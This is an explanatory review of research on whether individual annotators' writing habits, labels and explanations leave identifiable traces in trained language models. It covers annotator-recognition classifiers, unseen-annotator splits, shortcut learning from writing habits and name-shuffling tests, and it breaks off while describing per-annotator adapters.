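# Evidence that individual annotators' identities leave measurable traces in trained models

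## Annotation formats and what counts as a trace of an annotator

Machine-learning models for language learn partly from examples that people, called annotators, write, label, rate or compare. Annotators are usually paid and work on projects with a few dozen to several thousand people. They differ in vocabulary, strictness, knowledge and what offends them, and some of these differences may pass into the model. A trace is a measurable property of a trained model that depends on who annotated its data. How much can pass into the model, and whether anyone could link it to one person, depends first on the annotation format, which is the form in which the annotator's work reaches the training set.

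Suppose a user writes to a chatbot, "My neighbour's dog barks all night. How do I raise it with him?" An annotator, Ana, works on this item in each of the five common annotation formats. In four of them, she also sees a draft reply: "Tell him to sort it out or you'll ring the council."

| Format | What Ana hands in |
|---|---|
| Written text (her own answer) | "Catch him on the pavement, not at his door. Say you're shattered, say it's the dog, and let him be the one to suggest something." |
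| Explanation of a label | "Rude. It's a threat, and you still have to live next to him afterwards." |
| Category label (polite or rude) | Rude |
| Rating of helpfulness, 1 to 5 | 2 |
| Pairwise preference (the draft or a longer, softer reply) | The softer reply |

The annotator's own answer reveals a good deal about her through its short commands, British words and view of how to handle neighbours. Hardly anyone else would write the same sentences. Her explanation is also in her own words, but much of its content comes from the item, since most people who find the draft reply rude will mention the threat. The bare label shows only which of two categories she chose for the reply, and many other people choose the same one.

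Ana's rating also reflects how she uses the scale. A severe annotator gives a 2 where a lenient one gives a 3, even if they think equally well of the reply. A pairwise preference doesn't capture this difference, because Ana's severity applies to both replies and cancels out, leaving only her relative taste. But it can capture a preference that ratings miss. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) point out in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that an annotator may give two responses the same 3 for helpfulness and still prefer one of them.

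A choice between two replies carries at most one bit of information about the person who made it, and a five-point rating carries at most $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits. Identifying one of 40 equally likely annotators takes $\log_2 40 \approx 5.3$ bits, so it would require at least six binary choices even if the choices depended only on the person. They also depend on the replies, so the real number must be larger.

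How much of a single label belongs to the person at all? Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat the label $Y_{ijt}$ that annotator $i$ gives to item $j$ on occasion $t$ as the outcome of several components:

$$Y_{ijt} \sim f(\mu_j + \delta_{ij},\ \beta_j,\ \rho_i,\ \sigma_{ijt})$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the meaning that annotators share, $\delta_{ij}$ is this annotator's settled reading of this item, $\beta_j$ is the item's difficulty, $\rho_i$ is the annotator's stable tendency across items, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ is noise on a particular occasion. In one of the paper's examples, two annotators judge "You're being ridiculous" twice each. One calls it offensive both times and the other calls it inoffensive both times, which is a difference of reading. In another, an annotator without medical knowledge twice rejects a true claim about vitamin D. The same annotator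 accepts a claim about Venus on one occasion and rejects it on the next, which is noise. Only $\delta_{ij}$ and $\rho_i$ could leave a trace of an individual, and separating them from the other terms requires labels from several people on the same item, ideally with more than one label from the same person.

### How each record enters training

Written answers enter through supervised fine-tuning. A developer starts from a base model, which has already learned general language from a very large body of text, and trains it further to reproduce the annotators' answers piece by piece. For a prompt $x$ and an answer made up of word pieces $y_1, \dots, y_T$, training lowers

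$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to the next piece. Developers commonly leave the prompt out of this sum, as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, so the answer is all that the model learns to predict. Every turn of phrase in Ana's answer is therefore a target. The route has become narrower, though. According to Lambert, text generated by other models has largely replaced human writing at this stage, while for preferences the picture is more mixed and the leading laboratories still guard their human data as a competitive advantage.

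Annotators' written explanations can also leave traces in a model trained to reproduce them. Wang and colleagues trained some of their models to write an annotator's justification and then the verdict. If a developer discards the explanations and trains only on the labels, the wording of the explanations leaves no trace in the model.

Category labels are used to train a classifier, a model that outputs a probability for each category. Training penalises the classifier for giving the recorded category a low probability. A model trained on ratings usually predicts the rating as a number, and training penalises the squared error. Before training, most projects merge several annotators' judgments of one item into a single label, usually by average or majority, a step called label aggregation. If two annotators call the draft reply rude and a third calls it polite, the classifier is trained on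 "rude" under majority aggregation, and the third annotator's judgment has no effect.

Some projects go further and discard outliers. For each pair of responses, Wang and colleagues collected preferences from three to five annotators on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. They kept the three preferences closest to one another, averaged them and rounded. Scores of −3, 2, 2 and 3 would become a 2, which leaves no trace of the annotator who strongly preferred the first response. With scores of −3, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three span four points, so the item would be dropped. The rule makes the data more reliable by removing the judgments that most distinguish one annotator from the others.

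Pairwise preferences reach a language model indirectly. The developer first fits a reward model, a model trained on human preferences to score responses. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that an annotator prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

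The score of response $y$ to prompt $x$ is $r(x,y)$. Equal scores give each of two responses a 0.5 probability of being chosen, a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a probability of 0.73, and a two-point lead gives it 0.88. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible.

The reward $r$ depends only on the prompt and the response, not on who annotated them. If 70 of 100 annotators prefer $y_1$, the best-fitting lead is $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$, whoever the 70 were. If the developer takes a majority vote first, the other 30 annotators' preferences are dropped before training. One person's taste can still affect the model through the items that person judged. If Ana alone judged every question about neighbours, the reward model learned from her judgments on that subject.

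Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned starting point. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set the early pattern for this with InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote answers and ranked four to nine model outputs at a time. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, all from the same person and the same prompt, so the number of comparisons can greatly overstate how many independent judgments a reward model was trained on.

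### Individual, group and pool traces

An individual trace is a property of a trained model that changes when someone else's annotations replace one annotator's, while the base model, training procedure and items stay the same. A group trace depends on annotators who share a characteristic, such as age or political outlook. A pool trace depends on all the dataset's annotators together.

Ouyang and colleagues in effect claim a pool trace for InstructGPT when they write that their procedure aligns the model with the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their own annotators and researchers. Differences between pools can also appear in the data before anyone trains a model. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) got their multilingual judgments through one company and the rest through another, and the multilingual annotators gave hedged verdicts more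 often. The companies may have trained their annotators differently. But the multilingual prompts may also have been easier, so that the responses differed less in quality, as the paper acknowledges. Whenever pools work on different items, the items might explain a difference between the pools.

Evidence of a trace at one level, whether all annotators, a group or an individual, does not establish a trace at another. If all 40 annotators like bulleted lists, the model may acquire a strong preference for them, but that preference can't be traced to any one annotator. If Ana is the only annotator over sixty, an apparent trace of older annotators may be a trace of Ana individually.

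### Three claims and the proof each needs

The weakest claim is that annotators can be identified from the data they produced. The test is annotator recognition, in which a classifier predicts who produced each held-out example from the example alone. Its accuracy should be compared with that of always guessing the most prolific annotator, rather than with an equal chance for each annotator. If the most prolific annotator produced a quarter of the data, the baseline is 25%.

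Item content is the harder problem. If Ana received all the questions about pets, a program can "recognise" her by the word "dog". The cleanest remedy is to have everyone annotate the same items. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) use data in which four annotators label and explain each item, and they keep each item entirely in either the training half or the test half. They also shuffle the annotators' names at random within each item, 5,000 times, and compare the real differences between annotators with those the shuffles produce. Every shuffle contains the same explanations of the same items, so item content cannot account for a gap between the real and shuffled differences, and a large gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The base model's own tendencies need no separate control at this stage, because the claim is about the annotators' work, not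 a model trained on it.

A stronger claim is that a model trained on the task uses or retains this information. Three of the tests come from *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019), and they are not all equally relevant to this claim. In the first, every example is given an annotator identifier, a code that links all annotations by the same person without naming that person, to see whether the model does the task better. An improvement shows that knowing the annotator helps, but not whether a model without the identifier infers who the annotator is. In the second, Geva and colleagues train a network to recognise annotators and take its success as a sign that models capture annotator information, but a network trained on the task itself might not use the same cues.

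Geva and colleagues use an unseen-annotator split, in which no annotator contributes to both the training and test sets. If the model does worse on this split than on a random split of the same size, it may have relied on the habits of the annotators in its training data, or the new annotators may have written harder examples. To tell these apart, they move 10%, then 20%, then 30% of a new annotator's examples into the training set while keeping its size constant. The performance gap should shrink quickly if it comes from unfamiliarity with the annotator, but hardly change if the examples are inherently harder. Repeated training runs guard against chance. The trained model is also compared with the base model, which may already handle some people's prose better than others'. The same comparison is needed when testing whether the model retains an annotator's identity without using it. If a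 small classifier can identify the annotator from the trained model's internal states, that is weak evidence of a trace left by training if it does as well with the base model's.

The strongest claim is attribution, that some behaviour of the finished model comes from a particular annotator. Direct proof would mean training the model with Ana's annotations and again with another person's annotations of the same items, so that differences in content can't explain the result. Each version would be trained several times to rule out chance, and the behaviour should appear with Ana's annotations but not with the other person's. Starting every run from the same base model, and measuring the behaviour there first, shows what was present before Ana did any work. The behaviour should also resemble Ana's own more than that of similar people who never worked on the data. Retraining a large model repeatedly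 to study one annotator is expensive, so researchers often have to rely on less direct evidence. In the likelihood test for one writer, they compare the probability the finished model gives to new text by that person with the probability given by a reference model that never trained on their work. The finished model's probability should be higher, and by a larger margin than for writers who contributed nothing.

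A different kind of test measures opinion alignment, the similarity between a model's distribution of answers to survey questions and that of a human group. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) applies it to reward models by converting their scores for the possible answers into such a distribution. The survey respondents are generally not the annotators, and the calculation uses no information about the annotators. A model may match a group's answers because its annotators belonged to that group, because the base model already answered that way, or because of how the questions were worded. Calling the match a group trace would require knowing who the annotators were and showing that the model's answers change when the annotators do.

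## Written training examples: models that recognise the author

Geva and colleagues made the first systematic test of whether a model picks up the habits of the people who wrote its training examples. They used three English datasets for which they could identify who wrote each example. For MNLI, annotators read one sentence and wrote a second that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither, and the model has to predict which. For OpenBookQA, annotators received a scientific fact and wrote a multiple-choice question about it, including the wrong answers. For CommonsenseQA, they wrote multiple-choice questions linking two everyday concepts from a database.

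A few people wrote a large part of each dataset:

| Dataset | Examples | Annotators | Share written by the most prolific | Share written by the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 9.6% | 22% |
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 24% | 53% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 17.1% | 70% |

Five of CommonsenseQA's annotators wrote about 7,700 of its questions, while the other 127 averaged 26 each. Such an uneven split is common because researchers usually screen applicants and then give most of the work to the small group who did well. In every experiment, Geva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base, a small language model that Google released in 2018.

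### Telling the model who wrote each example

In the first experiment, Geva and colleagues put the annotator's identifier in front of each example as if it were an extra word, and compared the model's accuracy with and without it. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA, and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. The p-values, which give the probability of a gain at least that large if the identifier made no difference, were about 0.018, 0.12 and 0.0000005. The researchers count all three as improvements, but the CommonsenseQA gain isn't significant at the usual 5% level. The MNLI gain is no bigger than the CommonsenseQA one, but the dataset is so large that chance is a very unlikely explanation.

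So giving a model the annotator's identity as an input helps it on at least two of the datasets. At first, it seems odd that knowing who wrote a science question would help.

### How a writing habit becomes a shortcut

Suppose an annotator called Ben writes this question: "What makes a puddle disappear on a sunny day?" His options are "frost", "birds", "the moon" and "the sun's heat turning the water into vapour". Ben takes care over the right answer and makes up the wrong ones quickly, so the longest option is correct in 90% of his questions. In everyone else's it is correct 25% of the time, which is what chance would give with four options. If Ben wrote 200 of 1,000 questions, the rule "choose the longest option" is right in

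$$0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.25 = 38\%$$

of cases, without any knowledge of science. Training strengthens whatever helps to predict the recorded answer, and it makes no distinction between length and evaporation.

A model that can recognise Ben's questions does better still, since it can use the length rule on his and ignore length elsewhere. For example, Ben might often begin his questions with "What makes". The model could use those words to decide when to apply the length rule, even though they have no bearing on which option is right. An annotator identifier gives the model the same information directly, which would explain the gains in the first experiment.

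If a developer splits the questions at random, Ben's appear in both the training and test sets, and the test score overstates the model's knowledge of science. If the test questions instead come from Carla, who pads her wrong answers to make them tempting, the longest option is usually wrong, and choosing it, which worked on Ben's questions, lowers the score. A habit unrelated to the right answer doesn't distort the score in this way. If Ben's only peculiarity were using "What makes", a classifier could easily recognise him, but the model's answers might be the same as if someone else had written his questions.

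Habits of this kind can be very strong. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral the instructions that human annotators had received for SNLI, an older dataset like MNLI in which the first sentence of each pair is a photo caption. When GPT-4 had to contradict a caption, it often wrote that the people were "swimming in a pool". The phrase occurs more than 10,000 times in about 134,000 training pairs, and 92% of the sentences containing "swimming" are contradictions. Proebsting and Poliak then trained classifiers to label each pair from its second sentence alone. The classifiers got 86% to 96% right on the machine-written datasets and 72% on the human one. Guessing would get about a third right. One possible reason for the difference between the datasets is that each machine-written one has, in effect, a single author, whereas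 the habits of many human annotators partly cancel out.

However, not all of these patterns are specific to the author. A classifier trained only on the human annotators' sentences classified 88% of GPT-4's sentences correctly, a higher accuracy than it achieved on new human sentences. Anyone asked to contradict a photo caption is likely to think of an activity that rules out the one in the picture, and the human annotators most often chose sleeping. Other patterns come from the instructions. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022), an analysis of instruction examples, finds the words "What is" in 48% of the questions in one dataset and in 57% of the sample questions that its annotators had seen. For two other datasets, the most common pattern became much rarer when the annotators saw no samples. Comparing annotators with one another may not reveal these pool traces, because everyone read the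 same instructions.

### Recognising the annotator from the example

In the second experiment, on annotator recognition, Geva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base to predict which of a dataset's five most prolific annotators wrote an example, or whether someone else did. They report F1, a score between 0 and 1 that is high only if the classifier finds most of a person's examples and rarely attributes other people's examples to that person. On CommonsenseQA, the five scores were between 0.76 and 0.91. On OpenBookQA, the score for the top annotator was 0.8. On MNLI, all the scores were below 0.5.

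Based on the shares in the table above, a classifier that always named the most prolific annotator would get an F1 for that person of about 0.39 on OpenBookQA, 0.29 on CommonsenseQA and 0.18 on MNLI. The actual results on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA are far higher. The MNLI scores are poor, but a score of 0.4 there would still mean that the classifier had picked up some information about who wrote the examples.

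The model may have relied partly on subject matter, since the annotators worked on different items. The experiment is therefore evidence that the most prolific annotators in two of these datasets can be identified from their examples, but not that they can be identified from style alone.

### Questions from people the model has never read

The third experiment tests models trained on the task itself. To make unseen-annotator splits, Geva and colleagues held out either all the examples of one prolific annotator or those of a group of five people who had each written little. They compared accuracy on each split with accuracy on a random split of the same size. The table gives the range of differences in percentage points, and a minus sign means the model did worse on the unseen annotators.

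| Dataset | Five prolific annotators, held out singly | Five groups of occasional annotators |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | −13.5 to +8.2 | −23.3 to −12.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | −3.8 to +7.7 | −9.5 to +6.5 |
| MNLI | −3.0 to +4.6 | −4.6 to +2.5 |

Only the OpenBookQA groups show a consistent loss. The figures are rough because the groups are tiny. The group that lost 23.3 points had written 0.8% of the dataset, or about 44 questions, so a single question changes the score by more than two points. Over nine repetitions, the standard deviations for the OpenBookQA groups ranged from 5.5 to 8.5 points. Still, all five groups lost more than twelve points, and noise is unlikely to have moved all five so far in the same direction. The CommonsenseQA groups had standard deviations of 7 to nearly 11 points, and only one of them lost more than its own standard deviation. MNLI's groups were large enough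 to measure precisely, with standard deviations under one point, and some of them really did do better than the random split.

In the fourth experiment, Geva and colleagues moved up to 30% of a held-out annotator's examples into the training set to test whether differences in accuracy came from the model's unfamiliarity with the annotator or from the difficulty of the examples. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on the remaining examples rose quickly by 10 to 20 points for all five prolific annotators, which points to unfamiliarity. On MNLI, accuracy barely changed, so the differences there came mostly from difficulty. Geva and colleagues suggest that the model was less sensitive to any one annotator on MNLI because the dataset is large and its annotators shared the work more evenly.

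The CommonsenseQA result also helps explain the previous table, where the model did better on unseen questions from three of the dataset's five prolific annotators than on a random split. These annotators' questions were easy, which hid the accuracy the model lost by not having trained on their work. Accuracy on their questions also rose once the model had trained on some of their examples, so the earlier scores are not evidence against a trace.

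This is the paper's best evidence that a model trained on the task uses information about the annotator, but it has two gaps. First, Geva and colleagues moved examples only for the prolific annotators, not for the groups of occasional ones, so nobody knows how much of the 23-point loss was due to difficulty. Second, one person's questions may share content as well as style. If an annotator wrote several questions from the same or related concepts, moving some of them into training also gives the model relevant content. A random split would give it the same advantage, since related questions would appear in both the training and evaluation data.

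The experiment also does not establish attribution, although it comes fairly close. It replaces other people's examples with one annotator's while keeping the training set the same size, and the model's behaviour changes in a way specific to that annotator. But the new examples are about different things from the ones they replace.

### Later tests with human annotators

Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022), in *Cascading Biases*, report the same failure to generalise to new annotators in 1,225 reading questions written by 73 people. To find the habits responsible, they concentrated on signs of low effort, including spending little time, writing short questions, copying from the passage, reusing the same phrasing and putting the correct answer first. People who showed more of these signs tended to do worse on tests of whether someone stops to question an obvious but wrong answer. Models that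 saw only part of the input did better on these people's questions than on others, and models trained on their questions generalised even worse. If that holds in larger datasets, some of what looks like individual style is a trace shared by people who hurry.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *What Gives the Answer Away?*, came closer to repeating the original experiment. They used TVQA, a set of 152,545 five-option questions about television episodes, written by 1,413 annotators, and withheld the video and subtitles. RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained version of BERT, still answered 48.9% correctly, against 20% for guessing. For each of the ten most prolific annotators, they trained the model on the other nine and tested it on that annotator's questions. In nine of the ten tests, accuracy was lower than the 50.6% the model reached when all ten annotators appeared in both the training and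 test sets. They conclude that the model had learned the habits of particular annotators.

The comparison is misleading, though, because 50.6% is an average over ten people whose questions differ enormously in how easy they are to guess. A fairer baseline for each annotator is the model's accuracy after training on that person's own questions. Yang and colleagues give this figure in the text for four of the ten:

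| Annotator | Trained on this person's questions | Trained on the other nine people's | Reported difference from 50.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| w118 | 90.0% | 73.8% | +23.2 |
| w14 | 64.5% | 48.9% | −1.7 |
| w24 | 31.4% | 30.5% | −20.1 |
| w313 | 24.6% | 30.0% | −20.6 |

The two large reported losses, for w24 and w313, have little to do with unfamiliarity, because the model could hardly guess these annotators' answers even after training on their own questions. Unfamiliarity did lower the model's scores for w118 and w14, by about 16 points each, although in each case the other nine annotators supplied far more training questions than the one left out. The model beat guessing by 70 points after training on w118's questions, and by 54 points without having seen any of them. Those 54 points came from habits that w118 shared with the other annotators, or from general knowledge of how such questions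 go.

The main contrary result comes from *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019). Its annotators did the same kind of task as MNLI's, but over three rounds they had to write sentences that progressively stronger models would misjudge. Some annotators' examples went only into the test set. Nie and colleagues found a "negligible" difference between these examples and the test set as a whole, and concluded that their models did not rely too much on individual writing styles.

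Their figures don't fully support this. Without any training on the new dataset, BERT scored 19.8% on the whole test set and 19.9% on the examples from unseen annotators. After training on one round of the new data, it scored 35.0% and 34.2%; after two rounds, 44.6% and 43.2%; and after three, 50.5% and 46.3%. With all the available training data, the gap was 4.0 points for RoBERTa and 3.1 for XLNet. The unseen annotators' examples were no harder for models that hadn't trained on the dataset, and the gap grew with training, as expected if the models were learning the other annotators' habits. The true gap is somewhat larger, because the whole test set includes the unseen annotators' examples.

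A different mix of rounds in the two sets probably doesn't explain the gap. Before training on the new data, BERT did much worse on the first round than on the others and RoBERTa did much better, so a different mix would have moved their scores in opposite directions. Neither score moved by more than 0.3 points. But the paper gives no margins of error for the gap, and three to five points is modest next to the losses on OpenBookQA. The collection method probably helped keep the gap small, because an annotator whose sentences follow a pattern that the model already exploits will fail to fool it and has to try something else.

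Geva and colleagues proposed that dataset creators use different annotators for the training and test sets, and some have done so. *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (2021) describes a question-answering dataset in which 23 people wrote the training questions and six others wrote the test questions. This split prevents a model from scoring higher because it has learned the test annotators' habits, but measuring the size of that effect would require a second test set written by the original 23.

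### Instruction datasets and newer models

All these experiments use models from 2018 and 2019. Nobody appears to have repeated the four original ones with human annotators and a language model from 2025 or 2026, and the effects could be smaller or larger in newer models. BERT-base answered only about half the questions in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA correctly, so shortcuts had a lot of room to improve its score. A model that can already answer the questions gains little from learning that a particular annotator's correct answers tend to be long. But a larger model may be able to pick up fainter habits from fewer examples.

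In the older datasets, an annotator's habit affected the model's answers only if it helped predict the label, but a chatbot fine-tuned to reproduce annotators' answers can pick up any regular habit of wording, length or layout.

Some instruction datasets rely on so few people in some languages that one person's habits could leave a trace in a trained model. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) describes 204,114 prompts and answers contributed by volunteers in 65 languages. The median language had 15 annotators, but in 12 languages the five most active people contributed everything, and in Zulu and Sindhi a single person did. One contributor, with 3,684 contributions in English, Somali and Standard Arabic, misunderstood the format and submitted pieces of text with their continuations instead of questions with answers. A model fine-tuned on enough of these might continue a Somali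 user's message instead of replying to it. A developer could check for this effect by retraining without that person's contributions.

Singh and colleagues warn that the quality of individual annotators' work disproportionately influences some languages, but they don't test a trained model for this influence. Such a test would be hard to interpret for Zulu, which had only one annotator. Like the likelihood test for one writer, it would need text by other Zulu speakers to separate that annotator's habits from ordinary Zulu. In most languages, authorship is less clear because volunteers also edited one another's work. Edited answers were on average 25% longer than the originals, so a single answer may contain two people's habits.

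Lambert reports that text from other models has replaced much of the human writing at this stage, so recent work on recognising authors is often about machines. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), classifiers fine-tuned on model outputs identify with very high accuracy which model produced a text. *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026) examines how well this works after the text is rewritten. A classifier based on word frequencies identified the correct model out of seven for 98.7% of the original passages, and for 96.7% after translation into another language and back. Paraphrasing reduced this to 53.1%, and rewriting in a different style reduced it to 29.0%. The accuracy of a second classifier, built on a small language model, fell from 96.0% to 9.4% after the change of style, which is no better than guessing.

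A developer who uses a language model to rewrite annotators' answers in a house style may therefore remove much of what would identify each annotator. It is hard to estimate how much from these figures, because a human annotator's answers are likely to be less uniform than a model's and harder to recognise in the first place. Rewriting might also leave some of an annotator's habits intact, such as always recommending seeing a doctor.

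## Written explanations: separating the annotator from the item

Subject matter may have helped to identify the annotators in Geva and colleagues' datasets. It can't distinguish people who explain the same item, but their explanations tend to be alike, so one person's habits are hard to see.

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators label 500 sentence pairs from MNLI and explain each label in one sentence. One pair is about the Jesuits in Asia. According to the first sentence, little effort went into converting the local people, and according to the second, the Jesuits' presence helped to convert them. All four annotators called this a contradiction. Two of their explanations were identical except that one began "The Jesuit didn't make much effort to convert local residents" and the other began "The Jesuit did not make effort to convert local residents".

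Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2026) report in *Fine-Grained Perspectives* that VariErr's explanations average only about 14 words, which leaves little room for personal habits to show. Instructions can limit personal habits further. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) introduces LiveNLI, a similar dataset whose annotators had to refer to specific parts of the sentences, so their explanations were bound to include the item's own words.

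Even people who disagree about the label write similar explanations. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared VariErr's explanations using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes from texts. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The average similarity between two explanations was 52.9% when all four annotators chose the same label and 48.2% when they chose three different labels.

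The same researchers did find personal differences when they sorted the explanations by type of reasoning. One VariErr annotator drew on general knowledge to make an inference in 30.3% of explanations, and another in 13.7%. Among four LiveNLI annotators, the figure ranged from 16.4% to 54.3%. These differences are visible only across many explanations, since any single explanation might involve general knowledge simply because the item calls for it.

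Research on authorship has the same problem, because authors tend to keep to certain topics. Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, found that controlling for the conversation a text came from gave a better measure of style. Having every annotator explain the same item is a stricter control, and it allows an exact test of whether the differences between annotators are due to chance.

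### Shuffling the annotators' names

Chen and colleagues ran this test on VariErr and on a second dataset, which they call R2. For R2, four annotators scored 500 pairs of Quora questions from −5 (clearly different) to 5 (paraphrases) and briefly explained each score (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*).

For every explanation, Chen and colleagues measured 20 simple features, including its length, the variety of its vocabulary, its use of words like "might" or "clearly", and how many of the item's words it repeated. They then calculated how much of the variation in each feature goes with the annotator:

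$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_a n_a(\bar f_a - \bar f)^2}{\sum_a \sum_i (f_{ai} - \bar f)^2}$$

Here $f_{ai}$ is the feature's value in annotator $a$'s explanation of item $i$, $n_a$ is the number of explanations $a$ wrote, $\bar f_a$ is $a$'s average and $\bar f$ is the overall average. For length, $\eta^2$ would be 0 if all four annotators' explanations had the same average length, and 1 if each annotator always wrote explanations of one fixed length, different from the others'.

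Shuffling the names within each item shows how much of this would arise by chance. Suppose an item's four explanations are 24, 15, 12 and 4 words long. If one annotator is consistently terse, their name will often be on the shortest explanation in the real data, but only about a quarter of the time in the shuffled data.

On VariErr, the annotator accounted for 3.9% of the variation in an average feature, against 0.6% in the shuffled data. On R2, the figures were 12.9% and 0.7%. None of the 5,000 shuffles of either dataset produced differences as large as the real ones (p = 0.0002 for both). When the features were tested separately, with a correction for running 20 tests, 15 differed between annotators on VariErr and 18 on R2.

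So the habits are real but faint on VariErr, where the annotator's identity accounts for less than 4% of the variation in a typical feature. Some of them also reflect choice of label rather than wording. Because a shuffle moves each label along with its explanation, an annotator who often chooses "neutral" will also seem to have a habit of writing that something is unclear. Hong and colleagues found that the share of neutral labels ranged from 44% to nearly 60% across VariErr annotators.

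### Taking the item out of the explanation

Chen and colleagues next trained classifiers to recognise the annotator from a single annotation. They used 250 items for training and the other 250 for testing. With four annotators, guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| What the classifier receives | VariErr | R2 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the item, label and explanation together | 41.9% | 76.6% |
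| The 20 style features | 50.2% | 76.7% |
| Embedding of the label and explanation only | 52.9% | 86.7% |
| The same embedding with the item's content reduced | 56.5% | 87.5% |

For the last row, they took the embedding $e$ of the label (or score) and explanation and removed the part that points in the same direction as the item's embedding $q$, then rescaled the result to length 1:

$$e' = \frac{e - (e^\top q)\,q}{\lVert e - (e^\top q)\,q \rVert}$$

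For example, suppose an item has the three-number embedding $q = (1, 0, 0)$, and two annotators' explanations of it have embeddings $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0, 0.6)$. The explanations' similarity is $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$, which comes entirely from the item. Removing the item's direction and rescaling to unit length leaves only what the annotators did differently, $(0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1)$, and the similarity falls to zero.

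Simply subtracting $q$ would work less well. The first explanation would become $(-0.2, 0.6, 0)$, which still contains the item, with its sign reversed. Chen and colleagues confirmed this by trying to predict the item's embedding from each version of the VariErr embeddings. They could recover 50% of its variation from the full embedding, 18% from the label and explanation alone, 32% after plain subtraction, and 4.5% after removing the item's direction. Some of the item's content may survive in forms that this linear method can't detect.

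Most of the improvement on VariErr came from the simplest step, leaving out the item's text, which raised accuracy by 11 points. Removing the item's direction from what was left added fewer than four. The results on R2 are much higher partly because the embeddings include the scores that annotators gave. One annotator gave low scores to 59% of the question pairs and another gave high scores to 79%, so the score alone is a strong clue to who gave it.

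The classifier must have told individual annotators apart, not just recognised a group. According to Sarumi and colleagues, VariErr's annotators were three Chinese master's students in their twenties and a German postdoctoral researcher aged 33. A classifier that could identify only the postdoc would have to guess among the three students, and would be right about a third of the time. This one recognised the four annotators in 44%, 56%, 60% and 66% of cases, all above that rate. The easiest to recognise wrote very short explanations, such as "Irrelevant". The hardest often wrote "It is not clear whether", which is close to what anyone might write about a neutral item.

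### Why fifty explanations are easier to recognise than one

An accuracy of 56.5% is well above chance, but a wrong answer almost half the time is little use for identifying anyone. Averaging changes this. Suppose some measure of an explanation is the sum of the annotator's habit $s_a$, which is always the same, and noise $n_i$ from the item and the occasion. The average over $m$ explanations is

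$$\bar x = s_a + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} n_i.$$

If the noise is independent from one explanation to the next, with standard deviation $\sigma$, averaging $m$ explanations reduces its standard deviation to $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$. With 50 explanations, the noise shrinks about sevenfold while the habit stays the same size. For example, if two annotators' habits are $0.4\sigma$ apart, the best guess about which of them wrote a single explanation is right 58% of the time, barely above chance. For an average of 50 explanations by the same annotator, it is right 92% of the time.

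Chen and colleagues averaged the content-reduced embeddings of several annotations by the same person and trained classifiers to recognise these averages:

| Annotations averaged | VariErr | R2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.3% | 87.8% |
| 5 | 78.8% | 98.8% |
| 10 | 85.3% | 100.0% |
| 20 | 92.3% | 100.0% |
| 50 | 96.4% | 100.0% |

The last VariErr figure is less precise than it looks. Chen and colleagues drew 160 test groups for each annotator from about 230 annotations, so the groups of 50 overlap heavily. Without overlap, there would be fewer than five groups of 50 per annotator. The steady rise with group size is more convincing than any single percentage.

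With groups this large, the item's direction no longer needs to be removed. The embeddings of labels and explanations alone reached 97.0% accuracy for groups of 50, because averaging over many items had already cancelled out the content of individual items. Recognition also does not depend only on obvious quirks. When Chen and colleagues removed everything that the 20 style features could linearly predict, accuracy for the VariErr annotators was still 98%. What remained could include preferred kinds of reasoning and subtler habits of phrasing.

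All of this requires annotator identifiers, so someone with only anonymous explanations couldn't form the groups. This requirement also limits research. Hong and colleagues note that e-SNLI, a dataset of explanations for the older photo-caption sentence pairs, has no identifiers, so nobody can use it to follow one annotator across items.

### Models trained to imitate one annotator

To see whether a model could learn the annotators' habits, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. For each annotator they trained a separate adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. They trained each VariErr adapter on between 251 and 282 of one person's annotations, and each R2 adapter on 300.

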